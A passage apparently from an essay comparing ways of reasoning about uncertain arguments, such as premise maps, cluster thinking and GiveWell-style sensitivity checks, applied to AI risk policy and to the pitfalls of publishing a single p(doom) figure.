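Testing premises is the better choice when an argument is new and its terms are unclear. A premise map helps someone who is new to a long debate or deciding which research to fund. Cluster thinking suits a funder choosing between very different projects, but it is a poor way to persuade others, because even the person using it may not be able to explain the weights.

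People who use one method often borrow from another. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell says it makes sceptical adjustments to the main inputs of its explicit models and plans to check more routinely how much the results depend on each input. A government assessing AI risk could similarly use a model to find the inputs that matter, then check whether a proposed policy would still be worthwhile across the range of input values that informed people consider plausible.

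Publishing a single number is the riskiest choice, because people interpret the same number so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that 15% was about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic.
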